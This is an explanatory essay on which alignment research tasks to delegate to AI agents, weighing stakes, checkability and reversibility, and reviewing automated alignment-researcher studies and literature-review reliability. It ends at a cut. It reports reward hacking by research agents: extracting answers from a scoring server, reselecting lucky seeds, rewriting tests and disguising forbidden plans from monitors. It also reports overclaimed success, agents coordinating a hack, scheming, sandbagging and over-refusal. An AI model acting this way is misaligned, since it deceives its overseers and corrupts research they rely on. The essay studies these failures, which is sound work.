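# Which alignment research tasks to hand to AI first: a comparison by stakes

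## What makes a research task high-stakes

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. Alignment researchers work at AI companies, universities, nonprofits and a few government institutes. They spend most of their days as other machine-learning researchers do, writing code, training models, running tests and reading model outputs. AI agents now do part of this work. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a command line or a web browser, so it can carry out a task with many steps without a person directing each one.

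The plan to hand alignment research to AI predates today's AI agents. In *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Jan Leike (2022), then on OpenAI's alignment team, suggested that people need not solve the whole alignment problem themselves. He borrowed the title's term from product design, where it means the simplest version of a product that is already useful. People could build an AI system aligned just well enough to speed up alignment research, and use it to work out how to align more capable systems. The system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, since it could work faster and try many things in parallel. It also would not need access to the open internet.

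Much of Leike's argument depends on the claim that judging an idea is often easier than having one. If a researcher can tell a promising proposal from a poor one, a model can generate a hundred proposals, or a million, and the researcher can keep the best. Leike also argued that if people cannot recognise a good proposal even with AI help, proposals from human researchers will stall for the same reason. The main drawback he saw is that empirical alignment research is largely ordinary machine-learning work, so a system able to do it might speed up AI progress in general more than it speeds up alignment.

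The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, adopts the term "alignment MVP" but sets a higher bar, using it for AI labour that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that building an MVP of this kind is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond human ability. So if people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build the MVP first and then have its help with the remaining work.

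Carlsmith distinguishes this milestone from "hand-off", the point at which people no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring the safety or quality of the research. There is a wide range between ordinary help and hand-off. An agent that suggests search terms for a literature review is assisting, because the researcher still does the work. If the agent writes the review and the researcher uses it after checking a dozen citations, the researcher has delegated the task. Delegation means that people use the result without redoing it, though they may still check it. Under hand-off, the review would go straight to other agents, who would plan next year's experiments from it without any person reading it. Ryan Greenblatt describes a similar spectrum in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). A developer can defer to AIs on some tasks while restricting or distrusting them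 on others, and Greenblatt expects this partial deference to matter well before anyone defers to AIs on everything.

Which tasks, then, and in what order? Seven cover most of the field:

- running experiments
- reviewing the literature
- labelling the internal parts of a model, so that people can tell what each part responds to
- building the evaluations that models must pass
- red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its faults
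- setting research agendas
- weighing all the evidence on whether a model is safe

A person can judge some alignment research in a minute, while experts still dispute other parts of it after years. The harm a mistake can do varies at least as much.

### Low stakes, in words and in symbols

The most exact definition of low stakes comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who in 2021 called a setting low-stakes if a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. In such a setting, the AI system's average behaviour over a long time is what matters, because its developers can notice bad behaviour and train it away before anything irreparable happens. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, restates the formal version of this definition.

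Let the system make T decisions, one after another. Let ρ (rho) be the most that any single decision can cost, measured as the largest gap in value between one choice and another. Let k be the delay before developers can retrain the system on what has happened, counted in decisions. The goal is that the system's total performance should fall short of a perfectly aligned system's by no more than

O(ρk√T)

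where the O means "up to a constant factor". The square root comes from the theory of online learning, which studies systems that update as results come in. Early mistakes cost a good deal and later ones less, so the total loss grows more slowly than the number of decisions. Put ρ = 1 and k = 10, and ignore the constant. After 10,000 decisions the bound is 1,000 units, or 0.1 per decision. After a million it is 10,000 units, or 0.01 per decision.

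Retraining corrects mistakes only if the training objective is right. The mathematical guarantee also requires a convex problem, roughly one with a single valley for the training process to descend into. Neural network training is not convex, so there the bound is a goal supported by heuristic arguments. Even where the bound holds, it is useful only if ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake, because a good average over a million decisions can still include one that loses everything.

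Buhl and colleagues add a complication that matters a great deal for research, which is that some errors may survive training because the people or tools doing the checking cannot see them. If ε′ is the largest share of outputs that stay wrong for this reason, the bound becomes O(ρk√T + ρε′T). The new term grows in proportion to T because errors that nobody catches do not average out. With the numbers above and ε′ at 1 percent, it adds only 100 units after 10,000 decisions, but it equals the original term after a million and is ten times as large after a hundred million.

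Christiano's definition concerns an AI system's decisions under continual retraining, so applying it to research tasks is an extension. The square-root guarantee does not carry over, because a research result is not a decision and the people who correct it may never retrain the agent that produced it. The product ρk can still be used, with ρ as the most harm that a day's reliance on a wrong result can do and k as the number of days until someone corrects it.

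Mistakes of the same size can do very different amounts of harm, as two invented cases show. In the first, an agent writes a plotting script that swaps the labels of two curves, and a researcher starts two training runs at $400 each based on the plot. The next morning, a rerun prints the raw numbers beside the plot and the researcher sees the mistake, which has wasted $800 over one day. In the second, the agent writes a scoring script for a safety test in January, and one wrong line counts some dangerous answers as refusals. In May, the developer releases a model partly because it passed the test. Users get 100 dangerous answers a day from the model until an outside researcher finds the error in July, 60 days after the release. By then the model has given 6,000 dangerous answers, and fixing the script cannot undo them. The error did no harm in the four months before the release, but other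 people had time to build on the test and forget who had checked it.

Buhl and colleagues apply the definition to a hypothetical agent doing AI research, including alignment research, inside a data centre with no outside connection. The agent runs for a fixed period, say 12 hours, and does what would take people one to two weeks. It then sends out something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. Buhl and colleagues argue that this work is low-stakes because the agent can affect the outside world only through what leaves the data centre, continual training removes the misbehaviour that the checks catch, and the reset limits how many actions the agent can coordinate. They pessimistically assume that every remaining error is the worst possible. If sabotaging a paper takes some number Z of bad actions, and the agent's error rate makes Z of them in one run very improbable,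 the run counts as low-stakes.

The paper also lists ways this could fail. An agent might interfere with the reset, coordinate with later copies of itself, or write papers that mislead over a long period without containing a false sentence. According to the paper, the argument breaks down where a few errors are enough to cause disaster.

### Reversibility, checkability and access

We rarely know ρ or k for a research task, but some of its other properties are easier to observe. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven characteristics of a task that bear on whether to delegate it, including how far its effects can be undone, how hard its outcome is to verify, and what tools, data and permissions it requires. These three matter most in determining the stakes of a research task.

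Reversibility is how fully and easily people can undo the effects of a wrong output. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending one, and flagging a database entry with deleting the database. In alignment research, a wrong analysis of saved data is easy to undo because someone can fix the script and run it again. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, is at the opposite extreme because anyone may have copied them by the next day.

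Checkability is how reliably people, with or without tools, can tell a right output from a wrong one. A formal mathematical proof is easy to check because a computer can verify every step. It is harder to check the judgement that a model which behaved honestly in a thousand tests will also behave honestly in use. Checkability mainly affects k, because better checks reveal errors sooner.

Access covers the data, computers, model weights and permissions that an agent needs. A literature review may need only a folder of published papers, while testing a model's hacking skills may need powerful computers, an unreleased model and a realistic target. Access limits what an agent can do wrong, by accident or otherwise, before anyone has an output to check, and that limit can be high. In 2026, OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform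 where developers share AI models. Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* records the investigation by Redwood's chief scientist and two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

A task often rates high on one of these three properties and low on another. A memo proposing next year's research directions needs almost no access, and a team can drop it at any time before acting on it, but nobody can say with confidence whether it is right. If an agent deletes the only copy of an experiment's logs, the error is easy to see but impossible to repair. Tuning a training method on a large cluster requires a lot of access, but the result may be a single number that a colleague can reproduce overnight. A verdict on whether a model is safe to release may require only permission to read some documents, though it can have greater consequences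 than any other work at the lab.

Some tasks are hard to check because the most direct check cannot be undone. Charlie Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, calls these tasks "unsafe to verify" and contrasts them with making money. A developer could train an AI on the value of a pretend trading account, then a real one, then a whole company, with each stage giving more direct feedback at a risk that some would accept. But a developer who released a misaligned superintelligence could not adjust its weights after the catastrophe. Researchers therefore have to rely on safer substitutes, such as tests on weaker models or the opinion of human reviewers, which may not measure what they care about. Griffin thinks the importance of this problem depends partly on whether AI progress is continuous. If each model is only slightly more capable than the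 last, what researchers learned on one is more likely to hold for the next.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

How easily a task's output can be checked depends heavily on whether anyone can say what a good output would be. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) builds on Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an output meets them. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree, for instance about what a paper's results imply.

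A fuzzy task can still be easy to check. Almost everybody can recognise a bus in a photograph, though almost nobody could write down the rule for doing so. The harder cases are what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A developer can reduce random errors by averaging the judgements of more reviewers, but if the reviewers share a blind spot, adding more only increases confidence in the same wrong answer. Bowkis and colleagues give the historical example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light. Experiments eventually corrected that belief, and the mistake did no great harm. The researchers doubt that alignment can rely on later correction, since an overconfident safety assessment could lead a developer to release a misaligned model before anyone finds the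 error.

Real tasks mix crisp work with judgement calls. In red-teaming, writing the attack code may be crisp, but the agent also chooses which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenario and how to read an ambiguous reply. Even a file name can ruin a test. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for hidden motives as "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can see it. The code might run perfectly, but the result would be worthless because the model could tell it was being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make that mistake, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.

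Carlsmith instead sorts research by the kind of evidence available for evaluating it. In what he calls "number-go-up" research, the main question is whether an exact measure improved. AI developers have long had such measures, such as how well a model predicts the next word of a text, and alignment researchers have some too, such as how often a model cheats on tests. What he calls normal science has no single score, so researchers ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether the explanation fits the data and what it predicts next. He puts most empirical alignment research in this category, along with biology and physics. He also includes mathematics, because people are good at checking it. Conceptual research deals with questions that neither experiment nor formal proof can settle by the time someone must judge the work, so people can only think and argue about them. His standard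 example is philosophy. In alignment, conceptual research includes descriptions of how AI might cause harm, overall strategies, and arguments that a given system is safe.

The division depends on how research is evaluated, not on how profound it is. Relativity required an immense conceptual leap, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research because others could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Work can also change category, as it did when models became capable enough for researchers to begin experimenting on deceptive AI, which they could previously only argue about.

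The two schemes agree that a task with a number to raise is crisp and that conceptual research is nearly always fuzzy, but they differ on normal science. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about it, because people have a good record of evaluating the empirical sciences. Bowkis and colleagues stress that an alignment experiment usually measures a proxy, and they count drawing conclusions about the real question from that proxy among the hard-to-supervise tasks. Both can be right about the same paper, because its measurements may be easy to check even when its conclusion about the real question is very hard to check.

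Leike, then at Anthropic, reported in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that his colleagues had spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks without much progress, and did not really know why. He thinks developers can partly work around this by finding measures for more areas of alignment and refining them until they are hard to cheat. That would turn fuzzy tasks into tasks with a score to improve, but someone would still have to decide whether the score measures the right thing.

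### Why scheming calls for stricter checks

An agent can hand in bad work without any hidden plan. It may flatter the reviewer's opinions (sycophancy) or raise its score in a way that defeats the score's purpose (reward hacking), as when a coding agent rewrites the tests its program was failing. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Greenblatt writes that AIs oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they plainly have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures for two models from spring 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. People currently catch many such errors fairly easily.

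Bowkis and colleagues define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. A schemer may accept a low score today to protect an aim months away, whereas a reward hacker wants the score and has no reason to care what happens to the work afterwards. Carlsmith uses the analogy of a manager reviewing an employee's code. The review may be good enough to find honest mistakes but still miss a bug the employee has carefully hidden. Normally the manager also relies on knowing the employee, so the review doesn't have to catch everything. Reviewers can't rely on that kind of knowledge when an agent might be scheming.

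Where errors occur matters as much as whether they are hidden. Suppose an agent delivers 1,000 results, of which ten are wrong and five feed into the decision to release a model. If the errors fall at random, the chance that any of those five results is wrong is about 5 percent. A schemer that makes the same number of errors can spoil all five. An error rate measured on everyday tasks therefore gives little assurance about the tasks where ρ and k are largest. A schemer might also sandbag (deliberately hold back good work), and checking the quality of the work it submits may not reveal the loss.

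Carlsmith notes that human reviewers' good record in physics or biology is of limited help here, because those fields have seldom faced deliberate sabotage on any significant scale. In 2025, he thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming, and plausible that the first AIs able to do expert alignment research would not be either. But a developer who cannot rule out scheming has to rely almost entirely on checking the output itself. Carlsmith is therefore more hopeful about getting safe empirical work from a possible schemer than safe conceptual work.

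## Running experiments against a fixed measure

When a research task has a score, an agent can run experiments until the score goes up. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried this on alignment problems in two studies in 2026. It calls the agents automated alignment researchers (AARs). Each one proposes an idea, writes the code, trains a model, reads the result and decides what to try next.

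### A weak teacher and a strong student

The April study took its problem from earlier work at OpenAI. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, and nobody can test this directly yet. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) proposed a stand-in, in which a small model plays the human supervisor and a large model plays the system under supervision. The small model labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers train the large model further on those labels. GPT-4, trained this way on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, usually outperformed the smaller model on language tasks instead of just copying its mistakes, and closed about half of the gap between the smaller model's performance and GPT-4's own best.

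They called this fraction the performance gap recovered (PGR), a measure that later papers such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) have adopted:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The student's score is what the strong model gets after training on the weak labels. The teacher's score is the weak model's own score, and the ceiling is what the strong model gets after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60 percent of test questions right and the ceiling is 80 percent. A student that gets 75 percent right has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the teacher's score and the ceiling, so its PGR is 0.75. A student at 60 percent has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

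In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher and student were both Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion, so a training run took less than two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and the researchers had removed the correct labels from it. To score an idea, the agent sent its predictions to a separate server and received a PGR. The agents shared findings on a forum and uploaded their code for one another. The researchers stored both outside the sandboxes so that no agent could delete them by accident.

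Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. Their work totaled 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees, or $22 an hour. With the invented accuracies above, a student with a PGR of 0.23 gets 64.6 percent of questions right, and one with a PGR of 0.97 gets 79.4 percent right.

The comparison favored the agents. The two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. Two people working eight hours a day would put in 112 hours in a week, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit as often as they liked to the server that produced the final score. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made their test set more like a validation set, the data researchers use to tune a method before the real test. Some of the rise to 0.97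 may therefore come from fitting those particular questions.

Human researchers made a small but important contribution by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague suggestion to start from, such as reweighting the training data or using interpretability tools, which are used to study a model's internal workings. Without these suggestions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary of the study, reports that these undirected agents scored almost triple the human baseline, still far below 0.97. More detailed guidance did harm, because agents given a fixed workflow rushed untested ideas into full training runs, whereas agents without one tried small experiments first.

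Most of the resulting ideas are easy to follow. One, with a PGR of 0.68, trains the student first on the half of the examples the teacher is most confident about, then on all of them in smaller steps. Wen and colleagues report that they can understand and verify the agents' solutions in far less time than they would need to propose similar ones. That supports Leike's claim that judging an idea is often easier than having one, at least for ideas of this kind. Wen and colleagues expect harder cases later, because optimising only for the outcome does not reward agents for keeping their methods understandable.

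### Testing the methods on other data

A method can score well because it is good or because it suits the data it was developed on. Researchers usually tell the difference with a held-out test, which they don't use during development. Burns and colleagues set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks for this purpose, because they checked their methods against the correct answers many times while working on them.

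Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' ideas from the chat task on two new tasks, judging whether mathematics answers were right and whether code was right. They retuned numerical settings but did not change the methods. The best idea reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline for code. The second idea reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on the strong model's predictions before any training, which were much poorer for code.

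A trial on a commercial model went less well. Wen and colleagues adapted one idea to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example and corrects its labels accordingly, using the strong model's own preferences as a guide. The best version gained 0.5 points on a held-out evaluation, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary says the trial used the agents' most effective method, but the technical report gives that method's PGR as 0.78. The method that reached 0.97 has not been tested at that scale.

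### Four kinds of reward hacking

The agents also found ways to raise the score that had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher. Some exploited patterns in the data. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer every time. On the coding task, agents sorted solutions by which language model had probably written them and worked out which groups contained more correct code. The student was supposed to predict whether a program worked, but agents also got the answer directly by writing tests and running the program.

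Two more hacks relied on the scoring server. In the first, agents trained the same method with many seeds, the numbers that fix random choices in training such as the order of the examples. They kept the model that happened to score highest and used it to train the next one. In the second, agents extracted correct answers by changing their answer to a single test question, resubmitting, and seeing whether the PGR rose or fell. With 1,000 test questions and a 20-point gap between teacher and ceiling, one changed answer moves the PGR by 0.005, which is enough to show which answer is right. The agents did this for the five questions they were least certain about.

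The researchers had not predicted any of these hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Capping submissions helped only when the cap was very strict, at around ten across hundreds of hours of work. Under looser caps, the agents budgeted their submissions and used the same hacks. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

Held-out tests did not catch every shortcut. Each task had a second test set, meant to expose methods that worked only on familiar data. For chat and mathematics, this set came from different sources than the original data, and for code it held harder problems from the same source. On mathematics and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data still did well on the second set, presumably because the new questions shared those patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore ran the main search on the chat task, where they had found fewer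 shortcuts, and they recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

### Training out ten alignment failures

The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), tested agents on ten faults that commercial models can have. These included deception, sycophancy, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train it out of a small model with two to seven billion parameters. They began with a literature survey written by other agents. Each attempt allowed about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, and the agents could keep trying for up to 48 hours.

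Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that training closed. They then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third has an average of 57 percent but a geometric mean of 40 percent. If it closes nothing on the third, its geometric mean is zero, so an agent cannot score well by improving one benchmark and neglecting another.

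Several of April's loopholes no longer worked. Each agent now submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions and never saw the test questions. The held-out data was stored under a separate user account that the agents had no permission to read. Before training, each agent had to describe its method in a short paper, which it could not edit after seeing the result. One AI monitor read the code and rejected any method that trained on benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. Another checked that the paper matched the code.

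According to Anthropic's summary of the August study, the best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also appeared in nearly all the audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour in another.

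These results depended on having several benchmarks to improve at once. When Chen and colleagues gave a team only one benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model is processing), its best method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed 2 percent of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and widened the gap by 12 percent on a third. They repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, giving three teams of eight agents one benchmark each, and almost none of the improvement carried over. Some of the rejected methods had simply taught the model to refuse. In the worst case, the model complied with 6 percent of harmless requests, while the required minimum was 58 percent.

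### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 human researchers through a contractor to propose ideas. These researchers had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The study team implemented each idea and scored it on the same benchmarks. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the checks on general ability and scored above zero.

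Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers never saw a result and could not revise their proposals, while the agents learned from every attempt. They also note that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which biases it upwards. If all 150 methods were equally good, random error alone would put the highest score about 2.6 standard errors above the true value. The 28 researchers also may not have been the strongest in the field, since people at leading AI companies have more time and resources to develop an idea.

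The size of the agents' lead also depends on which human result they are compared with. Anthropic's summary reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and the researchers 20 percent, but the human figure is an average over six people's proposals. The agents' best method did 20 percent better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues conclude that people should choose or build the benchmarks, agents should search for promising methods, and people should then refine what the agents find. The difference in cost supports this division, since an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees and the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

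Starting from a human idea gave the agents no measurable advantage. Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches that each started from one of the researchers' proposals and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the scores were similar. On jailbreaks, they gave five agents five different human ideas, which made the search more varied at first, but the agents converged within about 20 methods.

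In April, by contrast, different starting points had helped a lot, possibly because the April suggestions were loose areas to explore, while in August each agent had to implement a complete proposal before trying anything else. All the August agents had also read the same survey of published research, so even those without a human proposal were building on human ideas.

### How much cheating the monitor caught

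After the runs, an AI monitor searched all 1,601 of the agents' transcripts for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones in full and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, it had built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer (some transcripts fall into more than one group). Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. None of the 39 became a reported result.

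The true rate could be higher. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models find reward hacking in the transcripts of research agents on 13 tasks, including one based on the April study. They collected 169 transcripts containing hacks, and had inserted most of the hacks themselves so that they knew the right answers. The median transcript contained 264 commands, only one of which belonged to a hack. On average, Claude Opus 4.8 found 55 percent of the hacking commands, and the newer Claude Opus 5, which did best, found 73 percent.

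Those percentages are not a miss rate for the August study, because a monitor can notice that an agent cheated without finding every command involved, and an inserted hack probably lacks the incriminating reasoning found with a real one. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, though it says this may not hold for future models. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Until someone tests the same monitor on agents that are, 2.4 percent is best read as the rate of easily found cheating.

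### Interpreting the results

Writing and running these experiments produces clear results, since the code runs or fails and the server returns a score. Chen and colleagues argue that the task is comparatively safe to automate because benchmarks fixed in advance determine whether a method works, so the outcome does not depend on open-ended human judgement. The benchmarks do show whether the score went up, but someone still has to decide what the score means. The August study gives several examples of how hard that can be.

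One question is how far a better benchmark score predicts better behaviour. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues used Petri to audit methods from different positions on the leaderboard. Petri scores bad behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

| Method's position on the benchmarks | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
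| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| At or near the top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement in the audit came from climbing to the middle of the leaderboard, and climbing further brought almost none. Chen and colleagues list three possible explanations and do not choose between them. The benchmarks may stop being informative once a model does fairly well on them, such small models may be unable to behave much better after half an hour of training, or the improvement may continue too slowly for an experiment with four methods per failure to detect. An agent that judged its work only by the leaderboard would have spent half its effort on gains that may not matter.

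A method failed the checks on general ability only if the trained model scored clearly lower than the untrained model, after allowing for random error. With 200 to 300 questions per test, that meant a fall of roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods made the model worse at following instructions, and five of them lowered its score by between 9.5 and 12 points, just inside the limit. Anthropic's summary says that the agents found fixes "without degrading capabilities", but the paper's appendix says only that the check "rules out a collapse".

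Chen and colleagues also revised their interpretation. The study first appeared on Anthropic's blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They later dropped "reliably", limited the claim to well-characterised failures, and changed "preserving" general capabilities to "largely preserving" them in the conclusion. The main results stayed the same.

The April trial on Sonnet 4 raises a similar question. The 0.5-point difference was clearly within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the model's preferences too crudely, since they tried only a forced choice between two replies. The method may equally have depended on features of the small models and the chat data. Another experiment could show which explanation is right, but someone has to decide whether it is worth running, and the PGR from the original task doesn't help with that decision.

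Li and colleagues describe a case from a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR, an evaluation organisation, saw agents stop training the moment they hit the target, and it needed the contest's human maintainer to distinguish these brittle gains from real progress. Agents can reach a target, but it may take someone who knows the problem well to recognise when the improvement isn't real.

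### From a test model to one meant for release

In the April study, the daily harm from a wrong result, ρ, was close to zero. Nobody was going to use the four-billion-parameter student, and outsiders could rerun the work because Anthropic published the code and data. The August study applied much the same loop to larger models and finally to an early version of a commercial model.

Twelve agents, each with eight graphics processors, had a week to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once, as measured by Petri, in two open-weight models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues expected the agents to find undesirable ways of doing this, so they rejected any model that produced gibberish, showed more signs of knowing it was being tested, became significantly worse on any of the ten behaviours or refused more harmless requests.

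On the 32-billion-parameter model, the last rule excluded the highest-scoring submission, which reached 48.0 on the combined scale but refused too many harmless requests. The best submission to pass every check reached 21.6, and its refusal rating was right at the limit. Over-refusal played a part in 69 of the 73 rejections. Several of the smaller models had similarly ended up close to the limit on lost ability. This is to be expected when a search keeps the highest score that passes, and it means that a side effect no rule covers can grow without limit.

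The last trial used an early copy of Claude Opus 4.8, saved partway through training. It had received some initial training with alignment data, but not most of the alignment training Anthropic gives a model before release. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 5, which scores slightly lower on a general capability index, because Chen and colleagues wanted to see whether a weaker model could align a stronger successor. To keep the trial cheap, they let the agents write training data but not change the training method. The agents tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8.

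This result is impressive, but the evidence for it is thinner than for the small models. In the small-model experiments, Petri was an independent test because Chen and colleagues did not use it to select any method. In the checkpoint trial, the agents worked directly to improve the Petri score, and the paper reports no separate test of the winning solution. The 65 percent also covers only the ten failures the agents set out to fix, whereas Anthropic's production training must address many others. Nor did Chen and colleagues check whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks, which could change the model's behaviour again.

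These gaps matter much more for a model meant for release. Suppose the 2,400 examples made Opus 4.8 behave better in the ten audited areas and slightly worse in one that nobody measured. If this happened in a test model, the developer could delete the weights and lose a few days' work. After release, every user would have the faulty model until someone traced the problem and Anthropic replaced it. If other agents had used it for alignment research by then, their results would need checking too.

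Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. An agent that gets a score every half hour can try hundreds of ideas, but not if each test takes a week. Rare or new failures may have no benchmark at all, so the agent has no score to improve. In both cases, developers are more likely to discover the fault once the model is in use, which increases k, the delay before correction.

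The task rates very well on reversibility as long as the trained model is disposable, but much worse once people depend on it. On checkability, it is easy to confirm that a score rose, but confirming that the underlying fault shrank is harder and takes several benchmarks, a test that was not used in the search and a person who reads the winning method. The access required can be modest, since most of this work needed only small open-weight models, a sandbox and a scoring server that the agents could not alter. The checkpoint trial required an unreleased commercial model, but the agents could only write training data, so people could inspect everything they contributed. At a minute per example, one person could read all 2,400 examples in a working week. Developers can reasonably delegate the search on test models now, provided that people decide what the results mean and test a method again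 before using it on a model they intend to release.

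## Writing literature reviews and research syntheses

Anthropic's August agents read a survey of earlier research that four other agents had written before they ran any experiments. Reviewing the literature looks like the safest research task to delegate. The sources are public, so the agent needs little access. The agent produces only text, which people can read before acting on it and withdraw if it is wrong.

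Readers also tend to like the results. OpenScholar, an open-source system that answers scientific questions using 45 million open-access papers, appeared in Nature in February 2026. According to Nature Asia's press release, *Computer science* (2026), its answers were more helpful than those of expert annotators about 50 to 70 percent of the time. *DeepSurvey* (2026) presents a system that writes whole surveys, which experts preferred to human-written ones 83 percent of the time.

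The fact that people prefer a review is weak evidence that each claim in it is right, and most people read reviews because they haven't read the papers. A review may cite papers that don't exist, claim more than its sources do or drop their caveats. It may also leave out important work, or treat several papers as independent when they all rest on one assumption. A reader can catch some of these faults in seconds but may miss others even after checking every citation.

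### Invented references

A language model without a search tool can easily cite a paper that doesn't exist, giving it a plausible title, real researchers' names and a real conference. In the OpenScholar study, GPT-4o invented citations 78 to 90 percent of the time. OpenScholar, which retrieves papers before it writes, cited about as accurately as human experts.

Search tools reduce the number of invented references but don't eliminate them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the web addresses that ten commercial systems cited. Depending on the system, 3 to 13 percent of the addresses led to no page and had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. The highest rate came from one of the two "deep research" agents, which run many searches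 and write a long report. The other agent's rate was only 3.5 percent.

Invented references also get past human reviewers. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that at least 53 of the 5,290 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, contained them, although three to five experts had reviewed each paper. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports nearly 300 such papers at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference.

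This is still the easiest fault to catch. Rao and colleagues wrote an 83-line program that tests whether an address works, and let three models use it to correct their own answers. The share of dead links fell from 5–16 percent to under 1 percent. The program could not classify another 10 to 20 percent of addresses, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors. A smaller model did worse because it ran the check and then proposed the same bad addresses again.

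Some invented references need a closer look. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, describes a reference with a real title and the right conference but entirely the wrong authors. Its researchers checked 464 suspicious references by hand and confirmed that 30 were invented. A program can therefore do most of the checking in seconds, leaving a person to spend a few minutes on each doubtful entry.

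### Real sources that do not support the claim

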